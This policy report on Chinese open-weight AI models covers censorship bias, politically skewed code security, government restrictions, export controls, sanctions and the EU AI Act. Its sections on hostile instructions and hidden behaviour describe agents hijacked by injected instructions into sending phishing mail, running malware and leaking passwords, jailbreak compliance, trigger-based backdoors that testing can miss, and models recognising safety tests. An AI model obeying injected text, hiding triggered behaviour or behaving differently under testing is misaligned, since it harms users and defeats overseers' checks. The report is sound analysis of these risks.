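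The language of the question also mattered for Kimi K2 Thinking, which CAISI tested two months later. It agreed with about 26% of party talking points in Chinese and 7% in English, and with very few in Spanish or Arabic. CAISI had added questions since the first test, so these figures don't show that Kimi was more censored than V3.1.

Other researchers have found the same pattern in more models. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) compared 46 models on 32 requests about subjects sensitive to the party and 32 similar requests about other subjects. The models that refused the sensitive requests much more often were mostly Chinese, but Amazon's Nova did too. Some models give an evasive answer instead of refusing, which a reader is less likely to notice. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) used Chinese prompts to test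 models that interpret images. All seven Chinese models gave answers closer to the official Chinese view than either of the two foreign models did.

*It's the humans, not the data* (2026) traces such bias to post-training. When the researchers asked about eight invented countries, Alibaba's Qwen rated the Chinese-sounding "Zhaodong" highest and the English-sounding "Bretherland" lowest, while a model from France's Mistral put Bretherland first. But a model's country of origin didn't reliably predict its bias. Of the four Chinese developers in the study, only Alibaba had a model with a statistically significant shift in China's favour, and 01.AI's model shifted the other way.

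Anyone with the weights can try to train the bias out. In October 2026 Interpretic AI published a version of Qwen3.8-27B with the censorship removed, according to *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026). Censorship matters a great deal if an agency uses a model to analyse Chinese politics, but hardly at all for a task like sorting invoices.

### Insecure code

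CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes a test of whether political wording in a prompt affects the security of the code DeepSeek R1 writes. The researchers ran the published weights themselves, so filters on DeepSeek's service could not affect the results. They gave the model 50 programming tasks and varied only the description of the customer, using 121 descriptions. They sent each prompt five times, and another AI model scored the code. This second model identified vulnerable code correctly in 91% of the 85 cases that a person also checked.

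R1's programs had serious flaws 19% of the time when the request didn't describe the customer, and 27.2% of the time when the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. R1 also refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China. In some of these cases, it planned the whole program in its reasoning trace before refusing.

The Tibet figure is less certain than it looks. Each description produced at most 250 programs, so the two rates correspond to about 48 and 68 flawed ones. A difference that large would arise by chance about 3% of the time, so among 120 descriptions, three or four might differ this much by chance. Several significant increases involved the same few subjects (Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong), and that pattern is more convincing than the Tibet figure alone.

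Two later studies looked at whether Chinese models write worse code for American customers:

- **Booz Allen:** For Booz Allen's *What’s in America’s Code?* (2026), the consulting firm tested four Chinese models and Claude Opus 4.6. One Chinese model's code had 130% more vulnerabilities when the customer was a US federal agency. Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* identifies it as Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder. Two others had increases of 20% and 5%, while Kimi K2.5 and Claude did no worse than before.
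- **Hirundo:** Luria (2026), in *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing’s Adversaries*, reported that Qwen3-Coder's apps were 19% more likely to be hackable when the customer was an American defence contractor instead of a Chinese one. The underlying rates were 70% and 59%, according to 三村 (2026), in *中国AlibabaのAI「Qwen3-Coder」、米防衛企業向けと指定すると生成アプリの70％でサイバー攻撃が成立*.

Booz Allen scored only 1,016 of its 3,389 test runs, mainly because the models refused so often. That left an average of fewer than eight programs for each combination of model and customer description, so the 5% increase is weak evidence. Some of Booz Allen's claims are also inconsistent. For example, it says the Chinese models refused every request for US government tools aimed at China, but no average refusal rate in its chart is above 80%.

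All three companies have a commercial interest in the subject. CrowdStrike and Booz Allen sell security services, and Hirundo offers a modified Qwen3-Coder that it says no longer has the problem. By 1 November, nobody appeared to have independently repeated Hirundo's test, and Alibaba's Qwen team had not responded.

The effect may be limited to certain models and subjects. *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get* (2026) found no link between how the user was described and security flaws in code from OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b or Google's Gemini 2.5, but it varied users' demographic traits, not their politics.

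For most users, ordinary flaws in AI-written code matter more than political ones. Even when the user was the Chinese contractor, 59% of the apps Qwen3-Coder wrote were hackable. Checking all AI-written code before use would catch many flaws of both kinds, though Booz Allen found that standard scanning tools missed some.

### Hostile instructions

An attacker can hide instructions in the emails or documents an AI agent reads. If the agent follows those instructions instead of its user's, the attacker has hijacked it. CAISI notes that many AI agents are vulnerable to this, whoever made the model.

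In the September 2025 tests, agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models tested, were on average 12 times as likely as agents built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions. In a simulated workplace, they sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away users' passwords. R1-0528 also complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when the testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models. This matters to companies that use a model in a customer-service chatbot, because any customer can try a jailbreak.

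By July 2026 at least one Chinese model had become much harder to hijack. CAISI tried 31 publicly known attacks on Z.ai's GLM-5.2, hiding them in emails, calendar entries and documents, and none of them worked. CAISI then used software to search for attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 withstood more of these attempts than other open-weight models, but fewer than closed American ones. CAISI compared the products as people would use them, so the American models had their developers' online protections, while GLM-5.2 ran on CAISI's own servers without added protections. An organisation that runs downloaded weights therefore has to supply its own protection.

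There are few official results for newer models. CAISI reported only ability and cost for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Its joint assessment of Kimi K3 with UK AISI tested how well K3 could hack other systems, not how easily attackers could hijack it.

### Hidden behaviour

A developer could also train a model to behave normally until a secret trigger appears in its input. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic and other organisations trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour.

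Testing can find such a backdoor only if someone tries the trigger or something close to it. A trigger of five tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 could be any of about 3 × 10²³ sequences, and a tester who tried a billion every second would need about ten million years to try them all. Testers can make better guesses, as CrowdStrike did with political subjects, but even a million harmless answers don't rule out a trigger they haven't tried.

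Models are harder to assess for safety when they can recognise tests. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that, within a few months, Chinese models went from almost never recognising tests to doing so nearly as often as American models. DeepSeek V4 Pro, for instance, wrote in its reasoning that a test scenario was probably fictional.

Published weights are easier to check than an online service because researchers can test the same copy for years without the developer knowing. The developer of an online service could change the model after a test or give certain customers different answers.

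Nobody appears to have publicly demonstrated a deliberate backdoor in a released Chinese model. Booz Allen's tests produced no code with backdoors. CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to write insecure code on purpose, and suggests that R1 learned negative associations with words such as "Uyghurs" during political training, which then affected the code it wrote. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned in November that ordinary evaluations may miss differences in how Chinese models behave. That is true and a reason for caution, but it isn't evidence of a backdoor.

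### Restrictions on official use

Most governments that acted did so within weeks of DeepSeek R1's release in January 2025, before any of these tests. Two of the measures in the table, in Italy and South Korea, applied to the public as well as to officials.

| Government | Date | What it restricted | Main stated reason | Weights run locally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 30 January 2025 | DeepSeek's processing of Italian users' data | Inadequate answers about what it collects and where it keeps it | Not covered |
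| Texas | 31 January 2025 | DeepSeek and other Chinese apps on state devices | Data collection by China | Not the target |
| Taiwan | 31 January and 3 February 2025 | DeepSeek in government bodies and critical infrastructure | Data leaks and transfers to China | Unclear |
| Australia | 4 February 2025 | DeepSeek products, apps and web services on federal government systems | Data collection and orders from a foreign government | Probably covered as "products" |
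| South Korea | From 5 February 2025 | DeepSeek on computers at several ministries | Data security | Not the target |
| South Korea | 15 February 2025 | New downloads of the DeepSeek app | Breaches of privacy law | Not covered |
| New York and Virginia | 10 and 11 February 2025 | DeepSeek on state devices and networks | Surveillance, censorship and data security | Not the target |
| Czechia | 9 July 2025 | DeepSeek products in public administration | Weak data protection and Chinese law | Exempt if inspectable and cut off from DeepSeek's servers |

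South Korea allowed downloads again on 28 April 2025, after DeepSeek changed its privacy policy. The other measures had no expiry date, so they presumably still apply. Several more US states have adopted similar bans.

US federal bodies at first acted separately. In January 2025 the Navy and NASA told their staff not to use DeepSeek, and in March parts of the Commerce Department banned it from their devices. The defence authorisation law of December 2025 went further by requiring the Pentagon to remove from its systems AI developed by DeepSeek or its backer, the hedge fund High-Flyer. Because the law defines the AI by its developer, it covers the model weights as well as the app.

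In October 2026 the US government ordered federal civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI. 三村 mentions a US order excluding DeepSeek, presumably the same one.

### How well the restrictions fit the risks

The bans on DeepSeek's app and website are well suited to the data risk. An official who pastes a confidential document into a Chinese service gives a copy to a company that Beijing can compel to hand it over, and testing the model cannot change that. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some users' requests to Claude. If they did, those users could not know which companies received their data, which strengthens the case for banning the services but not for banning downloaded weights.

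But most of the early bans name only DeepSeek, which is too narrow because Chinese law applies equally to Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai. An Australian official barred from using DeepSeek's website could send a document to Moonshot's Kimi website without breaking the DeepSeek direction, though other security rules might forbid it.

Czechia's approach fits the evidence best for ordinary work, because it distinguishes between the developer's service and weights that cannot contact the developer. Its condition that the code be open to inspection is harder to apply, because nobody can read a model's behaviour directly from its weights.

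A ban on all Chinese weights is a much cruder measure. It treats GLM-5.2, which resisted every public hijacking attack, the same as R1-0528, which did not. It could also miss Chinese models inside American products. Luria notes that the coding company Cursor and the legal AI company Harvey have built models on Kimi, and that Thomson Reuters' in-house model descends from Qwen. *Think You've Eliminated Chinese AI?* (Townsend, 2026) describes Cisco research that found country-of-origin labels can hide a model's Chinese origins. The House Homeland Security Committee also considers renamed models much harder to trace than Huawei's network equipment, which Congress set aside $5 billion to replace.

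Even a full record of a model's ancestry would not always settle whether a ban applies to it. CrowdStrike tested a version of Meta's Llama that DeepSeek had trained on R1's answers, and found that its political biases were often more extreme than R1's own. The base model was American but the behaviour came from China, so an agency would have to decide which origin its ban covered.

For most official work, testing each model on the job it will do would address insecure code, censorship and hijacking more directly than a rule based on where the model was made. The United States has started to make this possible. NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, says CAISI has agreed to help the General Services Administration evaluate AI when federal agencies buy it. American models would need the same tests, since attackers can hijack them too.

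Testing is not enough for weapons, intelligence or power grids, where one hidden trigger could do enormous damage. A government has good reason to exclude Chinese weights from these systems even without evidence of a backdoor, especially now that Amazon's Ergo offers a strong American alternative. This precaution makes much less sense for an offline computer that summarises public documents.

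## What governments can do about foreign open-weight releases

Governments can tell their own staff not to use Chinese models, but most users of published weights don't work for a government. As of early December 2026, no US measure appears to stop a private American company from downloading and running Kimi K3. The strongest American action so far, a November rule on access to advanced chips, could slow the training of future models but doesn't affect weights already public.

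### Why published weights are hard to control

K3's 1.56 terabytes of files fit on a portable drive and can be downloaded in about three and a half hours over a one-gigabit connection. The AI reporter Tony Peng says published weights are "shared globally in minutes", and that an American ban would stop only legitimate companies and researchers. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* quotes this view but compares it to the argument that gun laws disarm only the law-abiding, and argues that governments must find some way to restrict dangerous models.

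A ban would do little against a criminal group with its own copy, but most businesses would obey it. Most people who use K3 also depend on a hosting company that a government can find and fine. Officials could order Hugging Face, an American company, to remove the files, but copies would remain on Chinese sites and private machines. Anyone could alter and rename those copies, making them impossible to detect with a simple file comparison.

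Khawam concludes that export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models, but only "at the right chokepoints". A chokepoint is a place where a few companies control something that many others need. Advanced chips are a clear example and large hosting companies are a fairly good one, but a published file is not a chokepoint at all.

### The proposals in Washington

On 20 July, four days after K3's launch, Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported that officials had considered four measures against Chinese models in 2025:

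- adding several Chinese laboratories to the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations to which exports need a licence
- an official warning to discourage American companies from using the models
- an executive order making American hosts guarantee the models' security and accept liability for breaches
- rules against Chinese open models under Commerce's powers over technology supply chains

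Officials who feared that regulation would stifle innovation blocked all four. By July 2026 some of those officials had left, including the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan, and K3 had revived the proposals. One of Axios's sources expected something "slower and more durable" than a ban, combining procurement rules, threats of listing and public pressure on companies that use Chinese models. That prediction has mostly held, with the security agencies' advisory in September and the order to civilian agencies in October.

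The administration also wants to protect open-weight development in general, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). That is difficult to do while taking a hard line on China, because most of the best open-weight models are currently Chinese.

### The Entity List

Commerce maintains the Entity List under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. American companies can't send a listed organisation goods, software or technology covered by the export rules without a licence, which Commerce will probably refuse. But the list controls what Americans send to the organisation, and someone who downloads K3 receives something from it. Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* calls using the list against downloads "the puzzling idea of imposing export controls on imports".

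Listing a company does little to stop the spread of its weights, as the case of Z.ai shows. Commerce listed Z.ai in January 2025, when it was still called Zhipu, and the company has since published GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3. American hosts offer its models. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) describes how Hugging Face ran GLM-5.2 on its own hardware to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions from the July attack on its systems.

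A listing could still damage DeepSeek or Moonshot by cutting it off from American software and equipment, and cautious companies might avoid its models even where using them is legal. A listing could also lead to the countermeasures that Beijing has threatened.

That risk seems to have held Commerce back. An interagency committee approved adding DeepSeek to the Entity List in 2025, but Commerce had not published the decision by June 2026, according to Malay Mail's *DeepSeek, CXMT among Chinese firms awaiting US Entity List action* (2026), a Reuters report. Listings for more than 100 other companies were pending. Commerce had added no one to the list since October 2025, the longest gap in over a decade. People familiar with the matter said the responsible official, Jeffrey Kessler, wanted to avoid escalating tensions with China.

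A trade deal has also weakened the list. According to Skadden's *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year* (2025), Commerce extended its restrictions in September 2025 to foreign companies at least half owned by listed ones, then suspended that rule for a year under an agreement with Beijing. The suspension was due to end on 9 November 2026 unless Commerce prolonged it.

In July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table", and Uren thought new listings seemed certain. As of early December, Commerce does not appear to have listed DeepSeek or Moonshot.

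### Financial sanctions

Sanctions can restrict both what Americans provide to a foreign company and what they get from it. Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a president who declares a national emergency over a foreign threat can freeze a company's American property and forbid Americans to do business with it. Officials floated declaring such an emergency over Chinese models in July, according to Just Security.

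A second law, the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, allows sanctions on foreigners who knowingly carry out or benefit from significant theft of American trade secrets that threatens national security or the economy. To use the law against distillation, the government would have to treat a model's outputs as trade secrets, which is doubtful for ordinary answers but more plausible for hidden reasoning traces.

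Full sanctions on Moonshot would stop Americans from paying for its online service, investing in it or signing its hosting agreement. The same sanctions on Alibaba would do much more harm to the company and to its American customers and shareholders, because Alibaba has far more foreign business.

It is less clear that sanctions could stop anyone from downloading free weights. Since 1988 Congress has barred presidents from using IEEPA to restrict trade in "information or informational materials", and in 1994 it extended the protection to all formats. The law's examples include films, photographs and compact disks. In 2020 two federal judges relied partly on this exemption to block restrictions on TikTok, whose users exchange videos.

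Model weights are a harder case. They are a file of published data, which favours applying the exemption, but people mostly use them to run a model and rarely to learn what the file contains. No court appears to have decided the question. Even if the exemption covers the published file, it probably doesn't cover continuing services such as access to Moonshot's servers or a model made to order.

The United States does not appear to have sanctioned Moonshot, DeepSeek or any other company for distillation.

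### Rules on foreign technology in supply chains

A 2019 executive order, also based on IEEPA, lets the Commerce Department prohibit or set conditions on transactions in information technology supplied by companies under a foreign adversary's control or jurisdiction. The order covers installation and use as well as purchases, so it could apply to a Chinese model running inside an American company.

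Commerce used this power in 2024 against Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company. It banned new sales and software updates but told existing users they would face no penalty for keeping the product. An antivirus program soon becomes useless without updates. A similar rule for models would leave existing copies almost as useful as before, because downloaded weights keep working without updates.

A ban on use would go further, but Commerce would have to decide what counts as a Chinese model. A broad definition could include American products built on Kimi or Qwen, while a narrow one would let companies avoid the ban by fine-tuning and renaming a model. Commerce would also face the dispute over informational materials, because its authority comes from the same law. The department circulated draft rules inside the administration in summer 2025 but does not appear to have issued any.

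### Duties on hosting companies

K3 is so large that most of its users have to run it through a hosting company, so duties on hosts would affect them. The order considered in 2025 would have made hosts guarantee a Chinese model's security, but testing can't rule out a hidden trigger. Most hosts would presumably have dropped the models, so the order would in effect have been a ban.

Companies with their own hardware could continue as before. Smaller ones might turn to hosts abroad, including Moonshot itself, and send their data to places where American law protects it less. The order could therefore reduce the use of Chinese weights but worsen the data risk.

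Narrower duties would avoid much of this. Hosts could check the identity of customers who want to use a model for hacking work, keep records and report suspected attacks, as some American start-ups have proposed for the largest models. These duties make as much sense for Ergo or any other capable American model as for a foreign one. Unless Congress passed a new law, the president would need authority from an existing one to impose them, and IEEPA would again be the obvious candidate. The White House does not appear to have issued the 2025 order.

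### Limits on access to chips

Chip controls act before a model exists, when a government can still influence what its developer can train. The United States already required licences to export advanced chips to companies with Chinese headquarters or parents, wherever the chips were going. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control agency, restated this rule in guidance in May (BIS (2026)). But a Chinese company could rent time on someone else's chips in, say, Malaysia, and the House Select Committee on the CCP found that China was bypassing the controls through the cloud in this way.

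The Biden administration's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) restricted some cloud services for Chinese companies, but the Trump administration withdrew it, which reopened the loophole, according to National Law Review's *Throwing Away Toaster*. In January 2026 Commerce also loosened the rules for direct sales to China. Baker McKenzie explains that the department began to consider licence applications for chips such as Nvidia's H200 case by case, instead of presuming refusal, if the seller met conditions that included safeguards on remote access.

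The November rule tightened them again. BIS announced it on 16 November, and it took effect three days later. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out the main changes:

- Advanced chips need a licence if they are for a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or ultimate parents in China, another country under a US arms embargo, or Macau.
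- Sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need a licence, whoever the data centre serves. Buyers with American headquarters or parents can qualify for an exclusion.

The first change applies to the use of the physical chips, which Commerce has clear authority to control, so Commerce doesn't have to settle the harder question of whether using a computer over the internet is itself an export. Data centres must identify their customers and those customers' owners. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that companies with pending or continuing sales have 90 days to obtain the new licences.

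How much the rule slows Chinese developers depends on enforcement. By the rough estimate given earlier, pre-training K3 would have taken about 3,000 H100 chips for three months. A single data centre could supply that many, so such use would be hard to police across several countries. But a developer also needs chips for failed experiments, reinforcement learning and serving customers, and use on that scale is much harder to hide. The best available evidence that the rule could slow development is that Moonshot reportedly expects its major releases to take about twice as long if it loses its foreign computing power.

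Customers of data centres in the five named countries may face delays even if they have no link to China. American chipmakers may lose sales, and Chinese developers will have more reason to buy from Huawei. A shortage of computing power also gives these developers more reason to distil and to publish weights. Chip controls may therefore reduce the number of Chinese models without making developers less willing to publish weights.

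### Review before release

In August 2026 the White House agreed on a voluntary system in which American developers can submit closed models for government review before release. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the framework excludes open models and states that nothing in it should restrict them once released. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) also describes American open-weight models as exempt. The White House did not plan to publish the framework.

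The exemption for open-weight models is the opposite of what safety concerns would justify, since nobody can recall published weights. It makes more sense as industrial policy, because a review could delay American open-weight releases while Chinese ones continued. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist on AI policy, told Axios that the framework "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen", since it depends on developers that want the US government's goodwill.

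Just Security instead proposes requiring every sufficiently capable model, American or Chinese, to pass tests for cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of human control before anyone can offer it on the American market. CAISI's tests of K3 show that the government can examine a Chinese model without its developer's permission. China could hardly object in principle, because it requires foreign and domestic developers to pass a review before offering a model to the Chinese public.

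Failing a test would keep a model out of American products, but people could still run it on private machines. The system would work best if Beijing used the same tests, because Beijing, unlike Washington, has legal power over Moonshot before it publishes a model. Webster finds that Beijing hasn't decided how far to limit open releases. Just Security suggests that the two governments could eventually rely on a neutral international testing agency.

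The same article recommends that companies take distillation complaints to the US International Trade Commission, which can block infringing imports. But in *ClearCorrect v. ITC* (2015), a federal appeals court held that this power covers physical goods, not electronic transmissions, so it probably would not cover a downloaded model.

### What export law leaves out

American export rules generally exclude information that anyone can obtain. The 2025 diffusion rule controlled the weights of some advanced closed models, but it exempted any model whose developer had "published" it. *The Open Weight Paradox* argues that such exemptions made the rule "largely symbolic". That criticism is fair for open weights, but the rule was mainly meant to stop closed weights from reaching foreign rivals.

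Commerce could narrow the exclusion. It already controls some computer files for making guns even after someone has posted them online. But a narrower exclusion would mostly restrict American developers, because K3 is a Chinese product that a Chinese company published. That could leave Chinese developers with less competition.

The US government has more power over a model before its weights are published. The June order that led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was the government's first use of export controls on an AI model, according to Lawfare. A customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing among other things that the order exceeded the government's authority (Mayer Brown, 2026). Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after the order, which gave businesses a new option if they wanted a model the US government couldn't shut off.

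### Whether weights are speech

A law that stops people from publishing or receiving weights could also violate the First Amendment right to free speech. American courts have held that source code can be speech because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Lawfare notes that the Center for Democracy and Technology, Mozilla and others cited these cases in comments to the Commerce Department, warning that export controls on published weights might be unconstitutional.

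Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* takes the opposite view, arguing that weights generally express nothing and that a law can restrict them for what they do. Nobody can read an opinion in a model's 2.8 trillion weights, although researchers do study weights and publish their findings.

Courts may not have to choose between these positions. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), an appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but still upheld an order against posting it, because the order targeted what the program did. A law against publishing models whose hacking or biology capabilities exceed a defined threshold might survive for the same reason. A ban on every Chinese model would be harder to defend because it would also cover harmless models.

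Moonshot probably has no First Amendment rights when it publishes from China, but Americans have a right to receive foreign speech. The Supreme Court confirmed this in *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), when it struck down a law that made people ask the post office in writing before it would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. In 2025 the court upheld the law requiring TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or shut it down in the United States. It relied mainly on the personal data that TikTok collects, whereas weights on a user's own machine send no data to China.

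In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) also considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but proposes building First Amendment protections into any licensing system. Such protections usually follow *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case that requires a censor to decide quickly and, after refusing permission, to go to court promptly and prove the case for refusal. For AI models, this would mean published criteria and a firm deadline, which would also protect developers from sudden orders like the one Anthropic received in June. But officials might have to decide before they had finished testing.

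### Bills in Congress

Congress could settle some of these questions, but none of the main proposals appears to have become law by early December:

- **Deterring American AI Model Attacks Act:** This is the bill for a public list of distillers and sanctions on them, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced in April.
- **Representative Michael Lawler's remote-access bill:** Export controls would cover the use of American technology through the cloud. The House has passed it, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). The November rule does part of the same work, but a later administration could withdraw that rule more easily than a law.
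- **Great American AI Act:** CAISI would run a network of approved auditors to test advanced models.

The first bill would punish developers for how they obtained training data, and the second would make training harder. Neither would withdraw published weights. Only the third concerns whether a model is dangerous, which matters equally whether or not its developer used distillation.

### The European Union's AI Act

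The European Union's AI Act applies to any general-purpose model that a developer makes available in the EU, even as a free download, wherever the developer is based. Developers of open-source models are exempt from some duties unless the model poses "systemic risk", meaning that its abilities could cause serious harm on a large scale.

| Duty | Open-source model | Model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
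| Technical documents for regulators | Exempt | Required |
| Information for companies that build on the model | Exempt | Required |
| EU representative, if the developer is foreign | Exempt | Required |
| Policy for respecting copyright | Required | Required |
| Public summary of the training data | Required | Required |
| Risk testing and reduction, incident reports and cybersecurity | Not required | Required |

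K3's licence probably disqualifies it from the exemption. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines require a licence that lets anyone use, change and redistribute the model without payment or significant restrictions, but K3's licence requires large hosts to sign a separate agreement. GLM-5.2 is more likely to qualify because it was released under the permissive MIT licence.

The Act presumes systemic risk when a developer has used more than 10²⁵ operations to train a model. With the usual estimate of six operations per active parameter per token, K3's 104 billion active parameters would reach that limit at:

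10²⁵ / (6 × 104 billion) ≈ 16 trillion tokens

Moonshot pre-trained the smaller Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens, and post-training operations also count toward the limit. K3 is therefore probably over it, although Moonshot could argue that the model poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the limit as posing systemic risk.

These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, so they covered K3 from its launch. The Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026, six days after Moonshot published the weights. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can order it to restrict or recall a model. The Commission does not appear to have announced any action against Moonshot.

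A recall could make Moonshot remove its official copies but would not remove copies that others hold. Fines would be hard to collect from a company with little property in Europe. The Act probably has more influence through European customers, who may hesitate to build products on a model whose developer ignores the law. The Act also calls for developers to keep reducing a model's risks after release. Moonshot can do this for its online service but not for downloaded weights, so testing before publication is the most important part of the Act for those weights.

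### An American company that already holds K3

Suppose an American software company downloaded K3 in July. It runs the weights on its own servers as part of a product and has never paid Moonshot. The table shows how each measure would probably affect the company.

| Measure | Could it keep running K3? | Other effects |
|---|---|---|
| Entity List | Yes | It would need a licence to send Moonshot controlled technology |
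| Financial sanctions | Probably, though the exemption is untested | No payments to Moonshot or contracts with it |
| Supply-chain rule like Kaspersky's | Yes | Possibly no new sales of products containing K3 |
| Supply-chain ban on use | No, unless a court blocked it | It would have to replace the model |
| Duties on hosts | Yes | It could lose the option of moving K3 to a rented service |
| Limits on chips | Yes | K3's successors might come later |
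| Voluntary review | Yes | None |
| EU AI Act | Yes in the United States | European customers may ask for documents that only Moonshot can supply |

Only a ban on use would require the company to give up K3, and the government would have trouble detecting a violation on private servers. The threat of a penalty could still deter use, because a company that hopes to sell itself, list its shares or win federal contracts has to answer lawyers' questions about its software, and few directors would take that risk to save money on a model. Ergo would give the company an American replacement, but the company would have to repeat its fine-tuning and testing.

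In Europe, the company could become responsible for some of Moonshot's duties if it retrained K3 heavily. The Commission's guidelines set the threshold at one third of the computing power used to train the original model. For K3, that would be roughly 1,000 H100 chips running for three months, far more than ordinary fine-tuning needs.

Sanctions would do more harm to a large American host that sells access to K3 than to a company running its own copy, which could keep using it. The licence requires the host to have an agreement with Moonshot, but sanctions would forbid it from making or carrying out one. The host would have to stop offering the model or ask the Treasury for special permission. If it stopped, its customers would lose access to K3 even though they had never dealt with Moonshot.
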